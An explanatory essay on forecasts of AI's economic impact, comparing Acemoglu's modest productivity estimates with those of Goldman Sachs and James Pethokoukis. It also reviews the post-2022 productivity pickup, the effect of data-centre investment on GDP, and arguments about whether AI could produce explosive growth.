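That is the gain for the entire decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The abstract that Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quoted in April gives 0.71 percent, and a later version of the paper gives 0.66. Acemoglu thought even this was too high, because the experiments had tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn, while other work depends heavily on context and has no objective measure of success. Allowing for these harder tasks reduced his estimate to 0.53 percent. He expected GDP to rise by somewhat more, 0.9 percent, because automation also encourages investment.

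Acemoglu's weakest input is the 23 percent figure, which comes from research on computer vision. In that field, a firm may have to pay for a system that does one particular job, such as inspecting one kind of product, whereas a language model can do many different jobs with little extra development. Briggs similarly argued that each additional use will cost very little once the applications exist, and added that the cost of new technologies tends to fall quickly. Research on image recognition is therefore poor evidence for Acemoglu's proportion, though it could still turn out to be right, since firms have to reorganise before they benefit.

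His choice of experiments matters less. He left out one in which programmers using AI saved 56 percent, arguing that their code was unusually simple. Including it would have raised the average labour saving from 27 to 36 percent and his final estimate by about a third.

Hulten's theorem is also an approximation for small changes, and Acemoglu applied it to work that people already do. His calculation leaves out entirely new products and faster scientific discovery, an omission that *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises. Acemoglu told Allison Nathan, one of the editors of the Goldman debate, that AI could fundamentally change research, but that few if any such changes would come within ten years. He thought he and Goldman disagreed more about timing than about how much AI could ultimately do.

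### Where the gap comes from

People in this debate quote Goldman's forecast as 15, 9 or 6 percent. The 15 percent is the gain in output per hour once firms have fully adopted AI, and it includes the effect of the extra equipment and buildings they will add as the economy grows. Without that extra capital, the gain is 9.2 percent, which is the increase in total factor productivity (TFP). In the long run, capital per hour grows as fast as output per hour, so TFP accounts for labour's share of the gain. Goldman puts that share at 62 percent, and 62 percent of 15 is about 9. The 6.1 percent is AI's contribution to GDP by 2034, when adoption will still be incomplete.

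For a ten-year forecast, the fairest comparison is therefore between Goldman's 6.1 percent of GDP and Acemoglu's 0.9, a sevenfold difference. Briggs instead compared 9.2 percent with 0.53 and described both as TFP gains over the next decade. That makes the difference seventeenfold, but the larger number assumes full adoption. He then divided the gap of almost 9 points among the assumptions behind it:

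| Assumption | Acemoglu | Goldman | Contribution to the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could do | 19.9% | 25% | 0.3 |
| Share of those tasks that firms automate | 23% | All, eventually | 4.3 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | Higher, from a wider set of studies | 0.9 |
| Extra output from workers who keep their jobs | Less | More | 0.8 |
| New tasks, and new jobs for displaced workers | Left out | Included | 2.4 |

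Half the gap comes from different assumptions about how much of the possible automation firms will carry out. Replacing 4.6 percent of tasks with 25 percent in Acemoglu's formula, with nothing else changed, raises his estimate from 0.7 percent to almost 4 percent. Yet Briggs conceded most on this point. He was "very sympathetic" to the argument that much of this automation is not profitable today and may not be within ten years. He argues that it will be eventually, and Acemoglu's estimate covers only ten years.

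Briggs and Acemoglu disagree more directly about new work. Briggs cited research by the MIT economist David Autor and colleagues, who found that 60 percent of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu answered that such effects are "not a law of nature" and depend on which technologies people choose to build. Goldman's 2023 report contains some support for him, since it reproduces a study in which he and Pascual Restrepo found that technology had displaced workers faster than it created new roles for them since the 1980s. Goldman's forecast also depends on new jobs appearing over about ten years, a much shorter period than the eighty years Autor's evidence covers.

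### What Pethokoukis wrote in response

AEI lists his three responses on its page about productivity growth. *Are We Overestimating AI's Potential Economic Oomph?* appeared on May 29, 2024, and *AI's Economic Potential: Goldman Sachs Responds to Daron Acemoglu* followed a week later. *There's Nothing Simple About the Macroeconomics of AI*, a play on the title of Acemoglu's paper, appeared on October 28, two weeks after the Nobel announcement.

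The June piece came out on the same day as the news report *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption* (2024), which summarises the bank's reply. Goldman argued that falling costs would make far more automation worthwhile and that new work had historically replaced old. It also granted that the gains "may be more backloaded than is commonly appreciated". Pethokoukis's titles suggest that he thought Acemoglu's estimate was too simple, but they do not show which of Goldman's assumptions he accepted.

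Two arguments Pethokoukis makes elsewhere do bear on Acemoglu's paper. One is that firms must reorganise before a general-purpose technology raises productivity. This is a reason to expect larger gains after ten years but little before then, so it partly supports Acemoglu. The other is that AI could speed up research, an effect Acemoglu leaves out of his calculation. Acemoglu agrees that this could happen and doubts only that it will happen soon, so Pethokoukis would need evidence about timing.

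Much of what Pethokoukis believes about AI is therefore compatible with a small gain in the first decade. He and Acemoglu disagree most clearly about annual growth. Pethokoukis's estimate of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year is at least three times Acemoglu's, which is 0.9 percent of GDP over a decade, or about 0.09 points a year.

### Has Acemoglu changed his mind?

Acemoglu's forecast has barely changed. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* (2024), he defended a gain of about 0.5 percent as better than nothing, though disappointing. Eighteen months later, he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that he expected a TFP gain of about 0.55 percent over the next decade, with firms profitably automating about 5 percent of tasks and GDP rising by 1 to 1.5 percent.

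The estimate changed surprisingly little given how much AI changed. The savings in Acemoglu's formula come from experiments with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, but by 2026 programmers were handing whole tasks to AI agents. He answers that most studies still test easy, well-defined tasks that do not represent the economy, and that current models fail where human judgement matters most. For very large gains from automation, he said, "we really, really need something close to AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.

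Acemoglu is therefore pessimistic about growth largely because he is pessimistic about the technology. If AI came to affect half of all tasks and cut their total cost by 30 percent, his formula would give a gain of 15 percent, although the approximation is less reliable for changes that large. Pethokoukis can accept Acemoglu's method and still expect more from AI by arguing that its inputs are out of date.

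Charles Jones is harder for Pethokoukis to answer, because better AI models alone would not prove Jones wrong. Jones, the economist who once considered growth of 10 percent a year as a thought experiment, published an article on AI and the economy in summer 2026. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and accepts that its abilities will keep growing very rapidly, but he still expects only a modest effect on economic growth in the medium term.

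Adoption has risen quickly since Pethokoukis replied to Mims. Under 5 percent of firms used generative AI according to Goldman's 2024 report, and about 17 percent used AI according to the Census Bureau's March 2026 survey. That is still far below half of firms, the level at which Goldman's ten-year boom is supposed to begin. If adoption kept tripling every two years, it would reach that level in 2028, but it could easily take longer, since the firms that found AI easiest to use have probably adopted it already.

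## Has the boom begun, and how large does he now expect it to be?

American productivity has grown much faster since 2022 than it did before the pandemic. Economists disagree about the cause, but few think generative AI contributed much. In November 2026 Pethokoukis accepted a Federal Reserve paper's finding that AI explained little of the upturn, though he still expects AI to matter later. He estimates AI's effect at a few tenths of a percentage point a year, but hopes for eventual gains at least as large as those of the 1990s.

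### The pickup since 2022

Output per hour grew about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown about 2.4 percent a year since 2022. These figures come from *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

In the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). An annual rate assumes the quarter's pace lasts all year, so output per hour rose about 0.9 percent in those three months. Growth over the full year was 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so the previous three quarters must have averaged an annual rate of only about 1.6 percent.

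### A harvest, or fewer surplus staff?

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, thinks the gains have started. In early 2026 he wrote in the *Financial Times* that the latest data suggested America was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase". His frequent co-author Andrew McAfee quotes the article in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* and describes a bet between Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth averages more than 1.8 percent a year from 2020 through 2029. He could win without much help from AI, because growth from any source counts, including the 2020 jump that Gordon and Sayed attribute to layoffs.

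Daniel Rock, who developed the J-curve with Brynjolfsson, also expects him to win. But Rock told McAfee that the AI now showing up in the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to show up there. If so, it is a coincidence that productivity picked up around the time ChatGPT came out. All three men have a commercial interest in the subject, since they co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

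Luck thinks the upturn has little to do with technology. He argues that many firms kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to rebound, then gradually shed the surplus. If a firm that needs 100 people employs 103 and doesn't replace the next three who leave, it gets a one-time rise of 3 percent in output per hour.

The national figures fit this story. Labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–19, while output growth hardly changed. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from a norm of 3 percent a year to about 5 percent. Luck also compared industries and found that growth in hours later slowed most in those that had kept the most surplus staff. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, predicted which industries would slow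 most.

This is good evidence that AI did not cause the first part of the upturn, but Luck's industry data end in 2024. His account is also hard to reconcile with that of Gordon and Sayed, who think firms laid off too many people in 2020, not too few. Both can be right only if industries differed in what they did. Firms also eventually run out of surplus staff. Three years of growth at 2.4 percent instead of 1.3 leave output per hour about 3 percent higher, so firms would have had to start with roughly 3 percent more hours of work than they needed. That is plausible, but each further year of growth above 2 percent makes it less so.

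Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist, relies on a San Francisco Fed series that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) contrasts official productivity growth of 1.8 percent at the end of 2025 with 0.2 percent in the adjusted series. Frey calls both labour productivity, but the adjusted series measures total factor productivity (TFP). It therefore leaves out the benefit of extra equipment and would usually grow more slowly even if nobody were working harder.

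The puzzle remains even after correcting the comparison. Luck reports that adjusted TFP grew by 0.07 percent over the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent. With capital's share at a third, extra equipment could explain that gap only if capital per hour had grown by about 7 percent that year, but Luck finds that capital growth has slowed since the 2010s. So part of the gap must come from people working harder and machines being used more intensively, or from errors in adjusted TFP, which economists can only estimate indirectly.

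Frey expects AI's effect to remain small because people must check its work, which he calls a "verification tax". He cites a study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support staff by about 14 percent, and a trial in which experienced programmers became 19 percent slower. The trial tested AI tools from early 2025, so it is poor evidence about the agents of late 2026. The need for checking is a stronger objection in law or medicine, where mistakes are serious and there is often no quick test for them.

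Economists at the San Francisco Fed are more hopeful than Frey. Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, found no strong evidence yet of a lasting change, but thought the mixed signals resembled those of the early 1990s, before the computer boom. Luck rejects that comparison because hours worked were rising then and are falling now.

### What industries show

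If generative AI were driving the upturn, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries that use it most. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that industries with higher AI adoption had faster productivity growth. But adoption explained little of the national improvement, most of which came from a small group of industries.

The link may also be older than generative AI. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) grouped industries by exposure to AI. Productivity seemed to grow faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services, but the trends in all the groups had been fairly steady. A widening gap in growth rates between the groups would be better evidence of an AI effect than the gap itself.

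*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports a more favourable result. Its main model indicates that AI raises productivity, but the results became less robust when the researchers changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread.

### The data-centre boom

AI can raise GDP before it raises productivity, because building data centres is itself economic activity. Construction workers add to both output and hours worked, so their work adds little to output per hour.

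Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated how much this building has added to GDP. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending amounted to 1.3 percent of GDP but had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Furman assumed that three-quarters of the spending went on imports, which add nothing to American output. When he included the stock market boom, which encourages shareholders to spend more, the effect rose to 0.6 percent.

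These are total gains since mid-2024, not annual additions to growth. They also exclude any productivity gains from using AI. Furman thinks such gains are beginning, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

The import share is uncertain. JRJ, a Chinese financial news site, reports that Fed economists put it at about half. If so, around 0.65 percent of GDP would have gone to American producers, twice as much as under Furman's assumption. He thinks trade data point instead to an import share above three-quarters.

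Meanwhile, Furman found that private investment apart from data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. If the data-centre boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year, according to his model. Such a slump would be a poor test of whether AI makes businesses more productive.

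### Pethokoukis asks for patience

In July 2025 Pethokoukis passed on JPMorgan's view that the AI dividend had not arrived. In early 2026 he wrote in *The pause before the gale* that he expected AI to spread gradually through office software, logistics and medical administration, with productivity rising mainly in the minority of firms willing to rethink how they work. He compared this period to a mild "Engels' Pause", the early decades of British industrialisation when output grew but wages lagged. He expected productivity and wage gains "at 1990s levels and beyond" to follow.

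His evidence that a turning point might be near came from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which he understood to be arguing that AI's contribution would soon shift from capital deepening to TFP. The bank expected AI investment, including its productivity benefits, to add 0.41 to 0.43 percentage points to annual GDP growth in 2026 and 2027. This figure cannot show whether the shift is happening, because it combines spending on AI with gains from using it.

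He also cited the "task horizon", which METR, a research group that tests AI models, found was doubling roughly every seven months. Soto and colleagues explain that the horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the AI can complete at a given success rate, whereas he described it as how long an AI system can work on its own. It therefore measures how demanding a task AI can manage, so far mainly in software and machine learning, and is little evidence of how quickly a hospital or an insurer can reorganise.

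Morgan Stanley's number is close to the 0.3 to 0.5 points that Pethokoukis gave in The Dispatch, but the gains he hopes for later are much larger. Business productivity grew by 3.3 percent a year in the dot-com boom, up from 1.5 percent in the previous two decades. Repeating that acceleration would add 1.8 points a year, at least three and a half times his Dispatch estimate. *The pause before the gale* gives no date for such an acceleration.

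His smaller estimate could prove right even if productivity growth slows. If Luck is correct, the recent boost from shedding surplus staff will fade. If growth then returned to its earlier 1.3 percent and AI added 0.4 points, the total would be 1.7 percent, well below the recent 2.4 percent. Growth could also stay high for reasons unrelated to AI, so the headline figure alone cannot show whether he was right.

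He continued to urge patience through the autumn. In September, Pethokoukis (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Real-World Frictions* that AI might well have a major effect beyond the investment flowing into it, "but patience continues to be required". On November 16, in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying*, he called it "no surprise" that a Fed paper had found AI playing little role, if any, in the productivity upturn, but added that he expected AI to play one.

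The paper was almost certainly *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), which the Fed had published four days earlier. They concluded that AI's effect on national productivity appeared small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflected factors that predate generative AI, though they still thought large and lasting effects were likely. They finished most of their analysis in June, so it does not cover the strong third quarter.

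According to JRJ's account of the paper, only about 10 percent of workers used AI at work every day, and most firms that had adopted it used it in a few parts of the business. Its use in research and development was still relatively low. Pethokoukis hopes AI will speed up innovation, but researchers who seldom use it cannot yet be discovering much more with it.

Pethokoukis wrote that businesses would be "eager to tell us" when their AI bets paid off. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analysed 490,000 transcripts of calls between companies and investors. Companies were already talking about AI and productivity, but about 95 percent of the sentences linking the two concerned future gains. A shift towards reporting gains already made would be more informative, though executives have an obvious reason to exaggerate those too.

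Later in November, Pethokoukis (2026) wrote in *Business Is Still Trying to Figure Out AI* that firms were still trying to make the technology "operationally productive". By the end of the month, in *AI at the Ground-Level for Business*, he expected many established firms to learn how to integrate it and new ones to use it from the start, though he wrote that patience was "still required".

### Acela and San Francisco

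Pethokoukis places himself between two groups, though much closer to one. Pethokoukis (2026), in *How fast is transformative AI approaching?*, uses "Acela Corridor Consensus" for the view that generative AI is an important general-purpose technology but not a sudden break with history. The view is common among economists at big banks, government institutions and think tanks, and he named it after the train that links Washington, New York and Boston. The "San Francisco Consensus" is the view that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will arrive fairly soon, "for good or ill".

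In a July 2026 post, he wrote that he works inside the Acela Corridor "both geographically and intellectually". To check his own bias, he constantly looks for evidence that its consensus is too cautious. He thought recent signs of progress in AI suggested it was, but was not sure that any of them was conclusive. He also discussed a new Fed paper, probably one that Soto and colleagues had published five days earlier. They described the economy as being in a "buildout phase", with investment booming but no large effect yet on national productivity.

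The Acela group is less cautious than its name may suggest. It includes Goldman Sachs, which forecasts an eventual productivity gain of 15 percent, far more than Acemoglu expects in ten years. It also includes the Congressional Budget Office, which added an AI productivity gain to its main forecast for the first time in February 2026. Luck considers that premature. He estimates that if all of the labour-driven part of the recent acceleration proved temporary, the government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years.

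In *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy*, Pethokoukis (2026) reported a survey of economists, AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public. Roughly four in five people in each group expected little to have changed by the end of 2030. His expectation of gradual change is therefore conventional, though this agreement doesn't show that it is correct.

### Explosive growth

He was more excited three years earlier. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, rated explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", and Pethokoukis (2023) responded "I'll take it!" in *Could AI really generate explosive economic growth?* He had used Erdil and Besiroglu's work on deep learning in research that January. They defined explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 percent, so a recovery from a slump doesn't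 count.

They first argue that AI could let an economy build more labour. People take decades to raise and train, but a company can buy more computers. If AI can do almost any job, extra output pays for more AI workers, which produce still more output.

They also used a simple model to estimate how fast this could happen. It predicts growth above 30 percent a year if AI can do one person's work for less than $15,000 a year and the economy invests at least 20 percent of its output. A made-up example shows why. Suppose each AI worker costs $20,000 to build, never wears out and produces $30,000 a year. Investing a fifth of that output provides $6,000 per worker, enough to expand the AI workforce by 30 percent a year.

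Finally, they argued that even a one-time gain could produce explosive growth if it came quickly enough. If AI made the economy ten times larger, growth would average about 58 percent a year over five years, but only 12 percent over twenty.

Erdil and Besiroglu considered objections such as regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow adoption. Pethokoukis thought most of them could be overcome individually. His later caution doesn't strictly contradict this, because their study covered the whole century and his recent essays concern the next several years. But he now writes mostly about tenths of a percentage point of growth, even though AI has improved a great deal since 2023.

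Charles Jones's "weak link" argument is a good reason to doubt that explosive growth is close. Production depends on many tasks, and the ones AI cannot do limit the total, however cheap the others become. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, all of it necessary. If AI does 50 of those hours at no cost, the same people can make twice as much. In general:

output after ÷ output before = 1 ÷ (1 − share of work automated)

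Growth of 30 percent a year for ten years would multiply output almost fourteenfold, so AI would have to take over about 93 percent of all work within a decade. Automating the easier half of most jobs would fall far short. The formula leaves out new products and assumes that people can move freely to the remaining work, but it shows why nearly complete automation matters so much. Once AI does 90 percent of the work, automating another 5 percent doubles output. Jones also accepts this part of the argument. Pethokoukis quoted a 2014 paper in which Jones and John Fernald wrote, "If capital can replace labor entirely, growth rates could explode."

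Pethokoukis's near-term estimate looks modest by the same formula. An extra 0.4 points a year for ten years would raise output by about 4 percent, which requires AI to take over only about 4 percent of work. If AI took over the quarter of work that Goldman thinks it could automate, output would rise by a third. Spread over twenty years, that is about 1.4 points a year, not far short of the 1990s acceleration. These figures are upper limits because they assume that AI costs nothing and needs no checking. But Carollo and colleagues already cite the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and coding tools that speed up AI research itself. With technology this capable, a gain well above 0.5 points a year would require far less automation than explosive growth would.
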